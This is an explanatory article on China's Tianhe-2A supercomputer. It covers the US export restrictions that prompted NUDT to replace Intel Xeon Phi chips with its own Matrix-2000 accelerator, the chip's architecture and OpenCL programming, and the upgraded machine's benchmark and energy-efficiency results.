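# Tianhe-2A and the Matrix-2000 accelerator

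## Why Tianhe-2 needed a Chinese accelerator

Tianhe-2A, whose name means "Milky Way-2A", is a supercomputer at the National Supercomputer Center in Guangzhou, in southern China. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university in Changsha, designed it. The machine began in 2013 as Tianhe-2, which was the world's fastest supercomputer for three years and got most of its speed from an American chip, Intel's Xeon Phi. In 2017 and 2018, NUDT replaced the Xeon Phis with the Matrix-2000, a chip of its own design. The machine's speed on the standard test rose from 33.9 to 61.4 petaflops. A petaflops is a million billion arithmetic operations per second.

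Faster machines existed by the time of the upgrade, which drew attention mainly because US export restrictions had prompted it. In 2014 the US government refused Intel permission to supply chips for Tianhe-2, and in February 2015 it placed NUDT and the Guangzhou centre under export controls. The Matrix-2000 replaced a chip that NUDT could no longer buy.

### Tianhe-2 in 2013

A supercomputer of this kind consists of thousands of computers, or nodes, that work together on one problem over a fast network. Each node of Tianhe-2 had two host processors, Intel Xeons of the "Ivy Bridge" generation, which ran the main program and passed the heavy arithmetic to three accelerators, chips with many simple cores that do little except calculate. The accelerators were Xeon Phis from the first generation sold, code-named Knights Corner. With 16,000 nodes, the machine had 32,000 Xeons and 48,000 Xeon Phis,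 and TOP500 (2013) lists 3,120,000 cores in all.

TOP500 is a ranking of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, published every June and November by a small group of computer scientists. One of them, Jack Dongarra of the University of Tennessee, describes the benchmark they use, Linpack (HPL), in *A Look at High Performance Computing* (2015). The machine solves the matrix equation Ax = b for a dense matrix A, meaning one with few or no zeros. Solving n equations in n unknowns by elimination takes about (2/3)n³ operations. For Tianhe-2, n was 9,960,000, according to a copy of the November 2015 list from TOP500 (2015). That is about 6.6 × 10²⁰ operations, or nearly five and a half hours at the speed the machine reached.

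Rmax, the measured speed, is the number of operations divided by the time, and it decides a machine's rank. Rpeak is the theoretical maximum speed, with every arithmetic unit busy on every clock cycle. Tianhe-2 had an Rmax of 33.86 petaflops and an Rpeak of 54.9, so it ran Linpack at about 62% of its theoretical speed. Its Rmax was still almost twice the 17.59 petaflops of Titan, the American machine it pushed into second place. All these figures are for 64-bit numbers, the precision that most scientific computing needs. A high rank shows that a machine is good at dense linear algebra, but it is weaker evidence of how well the machine runs programs that spend their time waiting for data from memory.

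Most of Tianhe-2's speed came from the accelerators. Lu Yutong, an NUDT professor and a designer of the Tianhe machines, put the peak of one node at 3.431 teraflops in *Overview of Tianhe2 System and Application* (2015). Each Xeon Phi supplied about 1.0 teraflops (Feldman, *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops*, 2017). The three Xeon Phis in a node therefore supplied about seven eighths of its peak, and the two Xeon host processors supplied the rest. Making Tianhe-2 much faster without making it much larger required better accelerators, but not new host processors.

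### The plan to double it

NUDT intended to raise the machine's peak performance to about 100 petaflops, which no computer had then reached. Lu's team had planned to finish by the end of 2015, according to The Next Platform's *China Intercepts U.S. Restrictions with Homegrown Supercomputer Chips*.

Accounts differ on which Intel parts the plan called for. Feldman (2017), in *China Will Deploy Exascale Prototype This Year*, names Knights Landing, the next generation of Xeon Phi, with completion planned for 2016. But TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China* (2015), an item taken from the website VR World, says NUDT planned to double the machine to 110 petaflops by adding more of the processors and accelerators it already had. The Knights Landing version is more likely. The Next Platform's reporter had seen an earlier chart of the upgrade, which showed the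 latest Xeon Phi where Lu's 2015 chart showed the Chinese accelerator. Doubling performance with the old parts would also have required roughly twice as many nodes and twice as much electricity.

In July 2014, a month before Intel heard from the US government, *World's Fastest Supercomputer Gets even Faster* (2014), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported that a hardware upgrade would start in 2015 and that Tianhe-2 would afterwards run entirely on domestic chips. It also predicted that the machine would pass 100 petaflops by early September 2014, but its peak in the November 2015 list was still 54.9 petaflops. The article is therefore poor evidence of a settled engineering plan, but it does show that the idea of a Tianhe-2 without American chips was public before the United States cut off the supply.

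### How the United States cut off the supply

In August 2014, the US Department of Commerce told Intel that it needed an export licence to supply Xeon and Xeon Phi parts for "specific previously disclosed supercomputer projects" with Inspur, the Chinese server company that had helped NUDT build Tianhe-2. Intel applied for the licence and the department refused it. The story came out in April 2015, when Intel confirmed it to reporters. A spokesperson gave the August date to The Register for *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins*, though many later accounts date the cut-off to February 2015.

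The statement does not give the date of the refusal. Binus University's *U.S. Blacklisting of China's Supercomputers May Backfire* (2015), an excerpt from another outlet's article, dates it to autumn 2014, citing the Wall Street Journal. Deliveries may have ended earlier. Techwarm's *US government refuses Intel from helping China in updating its supercomputer* quotes an Intel spokesman, Chuck Molloy, as saying that the company stopped shipping as soon as the August letter arrived. Techwarm is a minor site, but its account is consistent with the licence requirement, since a company that has received such a letter cannot lawfully ship until it has the licence.

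The public measure followed on 18 February 2015, in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. In *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added eleven names to the Entity List, a register of organisations and people to whom exports of US items need a licence. Four were Chinese:

- the National University of Defense Technology;
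- the National Supercomputing Center in Changsha;
- the National Supercomputing Center in Guangzhou;
- the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin.

A committee of the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, made the decision. It can add an organisation by majority vote if specific facts give "reasonable cause to believe" that the organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Removing an organisation requires a unanimous vote.

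The Bureau's notice said that NUDT had used American multicore chips, boards and coprocessors to build Tianhe-2 and its predecessor Tianhe-1A, and that the two machines "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". MyJoyOnline's *Intel hit by supercomputer chip ban* explains that the relevant section of the export regulations covers the design, development or fabrication of nuclear weapons. The Bureau published no evidence for the belief and did not name a program or a user.

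NUDT's public statements about the machine neither confirm the charge nor rule it out. The university had announced that Tianhe-2 would be used for simulation, analysis and government security applications, according to TOP500's *Tianhe-2 (MilkyWay-2)*. The uses Lu cited in 2015 were mostly civilian, such as airliner design and a search through 40 million molecules for drugs against Ebola, but they also included combustion in scramjets, the engines of hypersonic aircraft. Some observers suspected that the US had a different motive. "I think the U.S. doesn't want the Tianhe-2 to reach 100 petaflops," Zhang Yunquan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told Computerworld. The Guangzhou centre declined to comment, and an employee there told the reporter for CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects* that the centre was "not very clear on this situation".

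Exporters now needed a licence to send the four organisations any item subject to the US export regulations, not just fast processors, and the usual licence exceptions did not apply. The requirement held whether a listed organisation was the buyer, an intermediary or the final user. Intel's actual customer, Inspur, was not on the list, but a sale to Inspur for a machine in Guangzhou still needed a licence. The rule took effect on the day of publication, without the usual public comment period, partly because the Bureau feared that advance notice would lead the listed parties to speed up their purchases. Goods already on their way to port that day could still be exported.

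The Bureau promised to review licence applications for the four Chinese organisations case by case. It set a stricter standard, a presumption of denial, for the other seven names in the notice, which were people and firms in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates that it accused of supporting the Haqqani Network, a militant group. Some headlines called the rule a "ban", which overstates the text but is close enough to what happened to Tianhe-2, since the department had already turned down the licence application for that machine.

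None of this affected chips already in China. Enough Xeon E5-2692 host processors had arrived for the 100-petaflops machine, according to insideHPC's *Tianhe-2*. NUDT therefore had to replace only the accelerator, which it could design around hosts it already owned.

### From announcement to installation

At the International Supercomputing Conference in Frankfurt in July 2015, Lu presented NUDT's plan to replace the Xeon Phi in the upgrade with a "China Accelerator" called Matrix2000. The rest of the plan was much as before, with about 18,000 nodes, a peak of about 100 petaflops and a power draw of about 18 megawatts, only slightly more than the existing machine's 17.8. She moved the planned upgrade from the end of 2015 to 2016.

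That was five months after the Entity List rule and eleven after the letter to Intel, and Lu could already give the chip's speed as about 2.4 teraflops, which proved almost exactly right. The Next Platform's reporter concluded that NUDT must have had it in development for some time. Part of that reasoning no longer holds, because it assumed the chip would be ready within a year, and it wasn't. But Lu also said that the design came from digital signal processors, with which NUDT had long experience, and The Next Platform took this as a further sign of earlier work. It seems probable that NUDT had at least the beginnings of an accelerator before the refusal, and that the refusal turned a side project into the only option, though no public document settles the question.

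The upgrade did not happen in 2016. That June another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place with a peak of 125 petaflops, so Tianhe-2 lost its rank and the chance to be the first machine to pass 100 petaflops. By January 2017 Feldman was calling Tianhe-2A "long-overdue" and was unsure whether it would keep its Intel hosts.

NUDT presented the finished design at a forum in Guangzhou on 18–20 September 2017. The Next Platform's *China Arms Upgraded Tianhe-2A Hybrid Supercomputer* (2017) describes a comparison of the old and new machines by Kai Lu, another professor there. The upgrade kept the Intel hosts but raised the number of nodes from 16,000 to 17,792, each with two Matrix-2000s in place of three Xeon Phis. The network, memory and storage were all getting larger or faster. Dongarra, who attended, found the work about 25 percent complete and expected a fully working system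 by November, according to HPCwire (2017). He said unspecified "delays" had made the project miss its hoped-for date of 2016, and estimated that NUDT had needed about two years after the embargo to design and build the replacement chip. If the work did begin before the embargo, the chip's whole development took longer than that.

The November 2017 TOP500 list still showed Tianhe-2's old score. The Matrix-2000 first appeared on the list in June 2018, more than three years after the Entity List rule, when TOP500 (2018) ranked the upgraded machine fourth with 61.4 petaflops.

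### Which machine an entry means

TOP500 lists some of these results under the machine's later name, "Tianhe-2A". The text on its June 2013 page refers to "Tianhe-2", but the table beneath it lists the same computer as "Tianhe-2A", four years before the first Matrix-2000 was installed. A June 2017 ranking by another benchmark also uses the later name (TOP500, 2017). The copy of the November 2015 list has "Tianhe-2 (MilkyWay-2)", which suggests that TOP500 later renamed the machine in its database and that this changed the name on the pages for earlier years.

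| List | Name in the entry | Accelerator | Cores | Rmax (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | Tianhe-2A | Intel Xeon Phi 31S1P | 3,120,000 | 33.86 |
| November 2015 (copy) | Tianhe-2 (MilkyWay-2) | Intel Xeon Phi 31S1P | 3,120,000 | 33.86 |
| June 2017 | Tianhe-2A | Intel Xeon Phi 31S1P | 3,120,000 | 33.86 |
| June 2018 | Tianhe-2A | Matrix-2000 | 4,981,760 | 61.44 |

The accelerator listed in an entry is a reliable way to tell which version of the machine the entry describes. An entry that lists the Xeon Phi describes the 2013 machine, whatever name it uses, and only an entry that lists the Matrix-2000 describes the upgraded one.

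## How the Matrix-2000 works and is programmed

The Matrix-2000, which replaced the Xeon Phi, has 128 small processor cores arranged in four blocks that behave almost like separate chips. Its peak speed is 2.4576 teraflops, about two and a half times the Xeon Phi's. But its memory is slow relative to its arithmetic, and programs written for graphics processors (GPUs) often need changes to run well on it.

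### From one core to the whole chip

Each core is simple and executes instructions strictly in program order, whereas a large processor such as a Xeon can start some instructions ahead of their turn. The core's speed comes from vector arithmetic, in which one instruction applies the same operation to several numbers at once. Each core has two 256-bit vector units and runs at 1.2 GHz. It performs 16 double-precision operations per clock cycle, according to Dongarra's account of the machine, quoted in HPCwire.

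A 256-bit vector holds four 64-bit numbers, so the two units together process eight numbers per cycle. The remaining factor of two must come from the fused multiply-add, an instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and so counts as two operations. The peak of the whole chip is then:

4 supernodes × 32 cores × 16 operations × 1.2 GHz = 2,457.6 gigaflops, or 2.4576 teraflops.

Each core contributes 19.2 gigaflops to the chip's peak, and each supernode, a block of 32 cores, contributes 614.4. With 32-bit numbers, each vector holds twice as many values, so the chip's peak doubles to 4.9 teraflops.

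A program that only adds, or only multiplies, can reach at most half of such a peak. The Xeon Phi has the same limitation. *A Benchmark Test of Boson Sampling on Tianhe-2 Supercomputer* (2016) reports that, on the old machine, a test program made up of fused multiply-adds ran at 97% of the Xeon Phi's peak, and one made up of separate additions, subtractions and multiplications ran at 49%.

The cores are grouped in clusters of four. The cores in each cluster share a data cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Eight clusters form a supernode, and a grid of eight routers connects them. The hardware keeps the caches within a supernode coherent, which means that when one core changes a value, no other core goes on using an outdated copy. The supernode's 32 cores can therefore work on the same data without special effort from the programmer.

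Each supernode has a link to each of the other three. WikiChip's *Matrix-2000* gives the speed of these links as 25.6 GB/s and their round-trip delay as about 20 nanoseconds. According to The Next Platform, the links can move blocks of data between supernodes' memories but do not keep their caches fully consistent, so software has to do that.

Each supernode also has two controllers for DDR4-2400, the ordinary server memory of the time, giving the chip eight memory channels. That count comes from Dongarra and from *MOCL* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2018), a paper on the chip's programming software written mostly by NUDT researchers, but The Next Platform reported four channels in 2017. A node's two accelerators have 128 GB of this memory between them. A 16-lane PCI Express 3.0 connection links each accelerator to the host processors. The chip draws about 240 watts at full load.

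### Why memory limits many programs

A DDR4-2400 channel makes 2.4 billion transfers per second of 8 bytes each, or 19.2 GB/s. The chip's eight channels together provide 153.6 GB/s. (Some tables list 143.1, which is the same bandwidth in binary gigabytes.) The chip can do 16 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so a program must do about 128 operations for every 64-bit number it fetches to keep the arithmetic units busy.

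Many scientific programs do far fewer operations per byte. Multiplying a large matrix by a vector, for example, takes one multiplication and one addition for each 8-byte matrix element fetched from memory, or 0.25 operations per byte. At 153.6 GB/s, the chip can do at most 38.4 gigaflops this way, 1.6% of its peak. Two of the 128 cores could do that much arithmetic, and the rest would be idle. Real programs are slower still, because no memory system delivers its full theoretical bandwidth.

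Linpack is a much easier case because it mostly multiplies matrices by matrices. A program can do that in blocks small enough to stay in the cache, using each number many times before fetching the next.

The connection to the host is even slower. PCI Express 3.0 with 16 lanes carries about 16 GB/s in each direction, roughly a tenth of the bandwidth of the accelerator's own memory. A program that sends its data back and forth at every step will lose most of the benefit of the accelerator, so programmers try to keep the data on the accelerator for as long as possible.

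### The design of 2015 and the chip of 2017

Apart from its speed, the chip that NUDT delivered differs considerably from the one Lu described in 2015. Her slides called the earlier design a "GPDSP", presumably short for general-purpose digital signal processor. A digital signal processor, or DSP, is a chip for processing streams of data such as radar or audio signals.

| | Design shown in 2015 | Chip delivered in 2017 |
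|---|---|---|
| Cores | DSP cores with long instruction words | In-order cores with 256-bit vector instructions |
| Storage on the chip | Dedicated vector memory and a global shared cache | Caches, each shared by four cores |
| Main memory | High-bandwidth memory | DDR4-2400 |
| Connection between supernodes | 4 TB/s | 25.6 GB/s per link |
| Clock | About 1 GHz | 1.2 GHz |
| Peak, 64-bit | About 2.4 teraflops | 2.4576 teraflops |
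| Power | About 200 watts | 240 watts |

Two of the 2015 features, long instruction words and dedicated vector memory, are typical of DSPs. With long instruction words, the compiler packs several operations into one instruction for the hardware to execute together. Dedicated vector memory is on-chip storage that the program fills and empties explicitly, whereas the hardware manages a cache automatically. The Next Platform reported both features from Lu's talk, but neither appears in any description of the finished chip. Zhang and colleagues state that the Matrix-2000 has no program-managed on-chip buffers.

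The switch from high-bandwidth memory to DDR4 probably affected performance the most. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor and is several times faster than DDR4. The Next Platform's reporter guessed, plausibly, that the reason for the switch was that high-bandwidth memory is difficult and expensive to make.

"DSP" is therefore a poor description of the 2017 chip, though Feldman still called it a DSP-type chip that year. It has ordinary caches, runs a small version of Linux and supports the same kind of threads as a desktop processor. Zhang and colleagues call it a many-core architecture and modelled their compiler on those for multi-core processors. The MT-3000, a later Chinese chip, fits Lu's description much better. *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (2026) describes it as the basis of a newer Tianhe machine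 and reports that each DSP core uses long instruction words and has 768 KB of vector memory. Perhaps NUDT put the DSP design aside to get the Guangzhou upgrade finished, but no public source confirms it.

It is also unclear which instruction set the cores use. Satoshi Matsuoka of the Tokyo Institute of Technology, who attended the 2017 forum, passed on a rumour that they were ARM cores, the family used in most mobile phones, with vector instructions added. The Next Platform reported this as a rumour, and it has not been confirmed. Zhang and colleagues refer only to "Matrix-2000 instructions".

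### Comparison with Xeon Phi

Dongarra judged that the Matrix-2000 offered about the same level of performance as Knights Landing, the Xeon Phi that NUDT had wanted to buy, but WikiChip describes the Matrix-2000 as "not nearly as powerful". A version of the boson-sampling paper dated after the upgrade lists figures for the Matrix-2000, Knights Landing, the older Knights Corner and Nvidia's V100, a leading GPU of the time. In the table below, the Matrix-2000's bandwidth is in the same decimal units as the calculation above, and the last column is the bandwidth divided by the peak.

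| Chip | Peak, 64-bit (teraflops) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Bytes per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon Phi 31S1P (Knights Corner) | 1.003 | 320 | 0.32 |
| Xeon Phi 7290 (Knights Landing) | 3.456 | Over 400 | About 0.12 |
| Nvidia V100 | 7.4 | 870 | 0.12 |
| Matrix-2000 | 2.458 | 153.6 | 0.06 |

Dongarra's judgement is generous but defensible for arithmetic. The Matrix-2000 has 71% of the 7290's peak performance, or about four fifths of The Next Platform's round figure of 3 teraflops for Knights Landing. His judgement does not hold for memory bandwidth. *Chebyshev Filter Diagonalization on Modern Manycore Processors and GPGPUs* (2018) takes 470 GB/s as the bandwidth that programs can attain on Knights Landing, three times the theoretical maximum of the Matrix-2000. That figure applies only to the small, fast memory in the Knights Landing package. For data that does not fit there, the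 7290 uses ordinary memory at 102.4 GB/s, which is less bandwidth than the Matrix-2000 has.

The old Knights Corner chips each had twice the memory bandwidth of the Matrix-2000, and each node had three of them. The upgrade cut the accelerators' combined bandwidth per node from 960 GB/s to about 307 GB/s, while their combined peak speed rose from about 3.0 to 4.9 teraflops. These figures are theoretical, and the attainable ones may be closer together. But there is no reason to expect that a program limited by accelerator memory bandwidth ran faster after the upgrade, unless it also needed the larger memory capacity. Memory per node, including the hosts' share, rose from about 88 GB to 192 GB.

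The Matrix-2000 also lacks half-precision (16-bit) arithmetic, according to WikiChip. The Next Platform reported the same in 2017, adding "as far as we know". Simulations seldom need half precision, but neural networks tolerate it well, and 16-bit numbers take half the space and memory traffic of 32-bit ones. Chip designers were already exploiting this in chips such as the V100, which has special units that multiply matrices of 16-bit numbers and add up the results in 32 bits, as *Matrix Engines for High Performance Computing* (2020) explains. Neural networks on the Matrix-2000 have to use at least 32-bit arithmetic, which peaks at 4.9 teraflops and puts more load on the chip's already limited memory bandwidth.

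### Turning OpenCL programs into loops

NUDT could not use Intel's software for the new chip and had to write its own, which supports two common standards, OpenMP 4.5 and OpenCL 1.2. With OpenMP, a programmer marks a loop in an existing program and the compiler divides its iterations among the cores. OpenCL requires more rewriting, but the same code can run on processors and accelerators from many manufacturers. Zhang and colleagues built the OpenCL system for the Matrix-2000, called MOCL.

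An OpenCL program has a main part that runs on the host and one or more kernels that run on the accelerator. A kernel describes the work for a single item, such as adding one pair of numbers. Each execution of the kernel is called a work-item, and the programmer gathers work-items into work-groups. On a GPU, the work-items in a group run side by side on many small arithmetic units. A supernode has only 32 cores, so scheduling thousands of tiny tasks on them would waste time.

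MOCL therefore turns each work-group into a loop. Suppose a program adds two lists of 1,048,576 numbers in work-groups of 256. There are 4,096 groups, and the compiler turns the kernel into a loop that performs the 256 additions in a group. MOCL starts 32 threads, one per core, and gives each thread 128 groups. The cores run in parallel, but the work-items within a group run one after another unless the compiler can combine several of them into vector instructions.

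Some kernels contain a barrier, a point that every work-item in the group must reach before any of them may continue. A single loop would break this rule, because the first work-item would run to the end before the second started. The compiler therefore splits the kernel at the barrier into two loops, so that all the work-items complete the first part before any of them begins the second. It stores any private value that a work-item needs in both parts in an array with one entry for each work-item.

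Each supernode is a separate OpenCL device, so a node with two Matrix-2000s has eight devices. An earlier manuscript of *MOCL* (2018) gives this number explicitly. The supernodes are very likely separate devices because all the work-items on an OpenCL device are supposed to share one memory, and the hardware keeps shared data consistent only within a supernode. To use the whole node, a programmer has to divide the data into eight parts, usually with one process for each, and exchange results using MPI, the standard library for passing messages between processes.

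### Gains from adapting to the chip

Running a work-group on one thread makes some operations faster. An atomic operation is one that no other thread can interrupt, such as adding one to a shared counter. It normally requires coordination between threads, which takes time. If only the work-items of one group use the counter, MOCL can replace the atomic operation with a plain addition, because those work-items never run at the same time. Zhang and colleagues tried this "lock-free" version on six programs. One ran 4.32 times as fast, while the other five sped up by between 0 and 28%.

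In OpenCL, the work-items in a group share data through local memory. GPUs have a fast on-chip store for it, and experienced GPU programmers copy data there before using it. The Matrix-2000 has no such store, so MOCL places local memory in ordinary main memory, and copying data into it only adds work. When Zhang and colleagues removed local memory from four programs, the programs ran 1.3 times as fast on average and up to 2.4 times as fast at best.

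The order in which a program reads memory can matter even more. On a GPU, neighbouring work-items should usually read neighbouring addresses, because they read at the same moment. On the Matrix-2000, each work-item runs alone, so it should read a continuous stretch of memory. Switching to this order sped up one matrix-multiplication program by a factor of 17.74. In the earlier manuscript's tests, it sped up two other programs by 3% and 1%, so the benefit depends on the program.

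Much existing OpenCL code was written with GPUs in mind, and optimizations that speed it up on a GPU can slow it down on the Matrix-2000. Zhang and colleagues observed that some GPU-tuned programs performed even worse on the Matrix-2000 than their serial versions. With OpenCL, users did not have to rewrite such programs from scratch, but they still had to retune them.

### What the MOCL tests measured

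The main test used 70 programs from five collections, including sample programs from Nvidia and AMD. Zhang and colleagues ran each program with 32 threads and with one. The average speedup was 7.1, compared with an ideal of 32. The best program reached 31.7, with 4,096 work-groups and a kernel that ran for 11 seconds at a time. Others had only one or two work-groups, which left most of the cores idle. A few ran slower with 32 threads because they launched a very short kernel more than 1,400 times and spent most of their time managing threads.

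The paper also compares MOCL with POCL, an open-source OpenCL system for ordinary processors. In POCL, each thread completes a batch of work-groups before fetching another, and the threads have to coordinate at every fetch, whereas MOCL assigns all the work-groups at the start. Zhang and colleagues measured the overhead by running a kernel that did nothing, with up to 100,000 work-groups, and found that it was lower in MOCL. This supports their scheduling method, but the test is not enough to support the paper's broader conclusion that their optimisations perform better than a leading open-source system.

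Zhang and colleagues tested runs across several nodes with CloverLeaf, a small program that simulates the flow of a compressible gas. With a problem of fixed size, the run time fell as they added processes up to eight, which fill one node, and barely changed beyond that. When the problem grew with the number of processes, the run time rose only slowly. They call the scaling good in both cases. That is fair for the growing problem, but not for the fixed one unless it was too small to occupy more than one node. The text mentions 256 nodes, but the graph of the fixed-size test covers only one to four.

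The paper does not compare the Matrix-2000 with a Xeon Phi or a GPU. Every speedup is relative to another way of running the same program on the same chip. The results are useful to anyone programming the Matrix-2000, but they don't show whether the chip was as good in practice as the one it replaced.

### A particle-transport program

Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested the chip on a program closer to real scientific work in *Large-Scale Heterogeneous Computing for 3D Deterministic Particle Transport on Tianhe-2A Supercomputer*. They adapted Sweep3D, an American benchmark that calculates how neutrons travel through a material. The program divides space into a grid of cells, and it can't compute a cell until it has finished the neighbouring cells on the side the neutrons come from. The calculation therefore crosses the grid as a diagonal wave, and few cells are ready to compute at the beginning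 and end of each sweep.

Li's team, also from NUDT, ran all the heavy calculation on the accelerators and left the hosts to pass messages. They used OpenMP within each supernode. Two libraries specific to Tianhe-2A handled communication between host and accelerator. These were faster than the standard method but required a separate program for each.

On the largest grid, 32 cores were 11.18 times as fast as one core, or 13.02 times if the program skipped a step that corrects negative values. On the smallest grid, the speedup was only about 4.7. The team then ran the program on up to 1.01 million cores, about a fifth of the machine, and enlarged the problem in proportion. Efficiency at that size was 52% of what it had been on 170,000 cores, so the run took nearly twice as long for the same work per core. Each process in these runs had a grid of the smallest size, so the supernodes were already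 using their cores poorly, even without the time spent on communication.

Li and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the dependence between neighbouring cells, which any machine would face. They also blame the chip because, they say, its supernodes could not communicate directly and every exchange between them had to pass through the host processors. This is hard to reconcile with WikiChip and The Next Platform, which both describe links between supernodes. Most likely, the links existed but the software available to the team did not let programs use them.

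## What the upgraded machine achieved

The upgrade made the Guangzhou machine 81% faster on Linpack, at 61.44 petaflops, and added less than 4% to its power draw. The upgraded machine ranked fourth in the world when it first appeared on the TOP500 list in June 2018, and it stayed on the list until June 2025. There is much less evidence of how it performs on programs limited by memory. The old machine had one of the world's best scores on HPCG, a benchmark designed to resemble such programs, but the 2018 HPCG lists have no result for the new one.

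### The machine as built

Tianhe-2A had 17,792 nodes, each with two Xeons and two Matrix-2000s, so it had 35,584 chips of each kind. A Xeon has 12 cores and a Matrix-2000 has 128, which gives the 4,981,760 cores in the TOP500 entry. Each pair of nodes shared a blade made of two boards, one with four Xeons and the other with four Matrix-2000s, according to Dongarra's report in HPCwire (2017). The Next Platform counted 199 racks, of which 139 held the nodes, 24 the network and 36 the storage.

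| | Tianhe-2 | Tianhe-2A |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 16,000 | 17,792 |
| Accelerators | 48,000 Xeon Phis | 35,584 Matrix-2000s |
| Memory | About 1.4 petabytes | 3.4 petabytes |
| Network speed per port | 80 Gb/s | 112 Gb/s |
| Network delay | 1.57 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| File system | 12.4 petabytes at 512 GB/s | 19 petabytes at 1 TB/s |

NUDT designed the network itself, as it had for Tianhe-2. The new version, TH-Express-2+, sends 14 gigabits per second over each signal line, up from 10, and its switches have 24 ports, compared with 16 before. The switches form a "fat tree", a layered arrangement with enough links in the upper layers to prevent congestion there. One half of the machine could exchange data with the other half at 161 TB/s, according to insideHPC's *China Upgrading Milky Way 2 Supercomputer to 95 Petaflops*.

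The upgrade improved some parts of the machine more than others. A node's peak speed rose by 56%, from 3.43 to 5.34 teraflops, but its network port became only 40% faster. The file system doubled in speed, while memory grew to almost two and a half times its previous size. Long simulations save their state at intervals so that they can restart after a failure. Writing out the whole memory would have taken about 57 minutes on the new machine, compared with 46 on the old one.

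### Two figures for the peak

Dongarra gave the theoretical peak as 94.97 petaflops, which follows directly from the parts. Each Xeon core does 8 operations per cycle at 2.2 GHz, so a 12-core Xeon peaks at 0.2112 teraflops. For the whole machine:

35,584 Matrix-2000s × 2.4576 teraflops = 87.45 petaflops

35,584 Xeons × 0.2112 teraflops = 7.52 petaflops

The accelerators therefore supplied 92% of the total.

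The June 2018 list from TOP500 (2018) gives a higher peak, 100.68 petaflops, for the same number of cores, so extra nodes can't explain the difference. The entry still gives the Xeons' clock as 2.2 GHz. If that is right, the Matrix-2000s must account for 93.16 petaflops, or 2.62 teraflops each, which implies a clock of about 1.28 GHz instead of 1.2. This is an inference, since TOP500 gives neither the accelerator's clock speed nor a reason for the change. An increase of that size would have been just enough to pass NUDT's old target of 100 petaflops, which the design presented in 2017 had narrowly missed.

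The listed peak performance rose by 83%. The Next Platform (2018) reported a rise of 54.5%, but that is the old peak as a percentage of the new one.

### The Linpack results

NUDT presented the first Linpack result at the Guangzhou forum in September 2017, before the upgrade was complete. The trial used 4,096 nodes, a little under a quarter of the machine. insideHPC gives the result as "13.98TF(64.0%)", but the unit has to be petaflops, because 13.98 petaflops is 64% of the 21.86-petaflop peak of 4,096 nodes.

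The full machine reached 61.44 petaflops on Linpack in 2018, which is 61.0% of its listed peak, compared with 61.7% for the old machine. NUDT's new chip and software were therefore about as efficient as the Intel parts they replaced, a good result for a first version. Other accelerated machines on the same list did about as well, including the two new American leaders, Summit and Sierra, which use Nvidia's V100 and reached 65% and 60% of their peaks.

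The comparison with the trial is less clear. Each node averaged 3.41 teraflops in the trial and 3.45 in the full run, a gain of only 1%. If NUDT had raised the accelerators' clock by 6 or 7%, most of the expected gain is missing from the result. Some loss is normal, because a larger run spends more time on communication. The chips may also have failed to hold the higher clock throughout the run. The 2018 score is 64.7% of the original design's peak of 94.97 petaflops.

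Most of the improvement came from faster nodes. The Linpack speed of each node rose by 63%, while the number of nodes rose by only 11%.

### Energy efficiency

The Next Platform's 2017 article compares a Linpack result with a theoretical peak when it reports that the upgrade raised energy efficiency from 1.9 to 5.3 gigaflops per watt, an almost threefold gain. The 1.9 is the Linpack figure, listed as 1,901.5 megaflops per watt in the June 2014 efficiency ranking from TOP500 (2014). The 5.3 is the theoretical peak of 94.97 petaflops divided by 18 megawatts.

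TOP500 lists the power of the old machine as 17,808 kilowatts and that of the new one as 18,482. On a consistent basis, the improvement is a factor of about 1.7 or 1.8:

| Gigaflops per watt | Tianhe-2 | Tianhe-2A | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linpack speed, listed power | 1.90 | 3.32 | 1.75 |
| Listed peak, listed power | 3.08 | 5.45 | 1.77 |
| Peak and power as given in 2017 | 3.08 | 5.28 | 1.71 |

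Tianhe-2A's 3.32 gigaflops per watt was poor by the standards of 2018. Summit reached 13.9 and Sunway TaihuLight 6.05. Trinity and Cori are more useful comparisons, because these two American machines got most of their speed from Knights Landing, the Xeon Phi that NUDT had probably meant to buy. They reached 3.68 and 3.56, so Tianhe-2A was only slightly less efficient with the Chinese chip than it might have been with Intel's. The comparison is rough, because Knights Landing ran those machines' programs by itself, without a separate host processor in the node.

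The accelerator only partly explains the low figure. At 240 watts each, the Matrix-2000s together would draw 8.5 megawatts, less than half of the machine's total. The rest went to other parts, including more than 35,000 Xeons of a 2013 design that contributed 8% of the peak performance.

### The missing HPCG result

HPCG (High-Performance Conjugate Gradient) also solves a system of linear equations, but its matrix is sparse, meaning nearly all the entries are zero. The program repeatedly multiplies this matrix by a vector, so memory bandwidth largely determines the score. Supercomputers typically reach a few percent of their peak performance or less.

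Tianhe-2 scored 580 teraflops on the HPCG benchmark, about 1% of its peak speed. That score ranked first on the June 2014 list on the benchmark's website (HPCG, 2014). In November 2017 the same score still ranked second, according to TOP500, behind Japan's K computer, which scored 603 teraflops with less than a third of Tianhe-2's Linpack speed.

The Guangzhou machine disappeared from the TOP500 list of HPCG results in June 2018. None of the 65 entries on that list uses the Matrix-2000, and neither does any entry on the November 2018 list. The machine's old score would have ranked fourth in June, so it did not drop out for being too slow. Most likely, TOP500 removed the result because the hardware that produced it was gone, and NUDT did not submit a new one. A smaller NUDT machine in Lüliang, which still had its Xeon Phis, remained on both lists.

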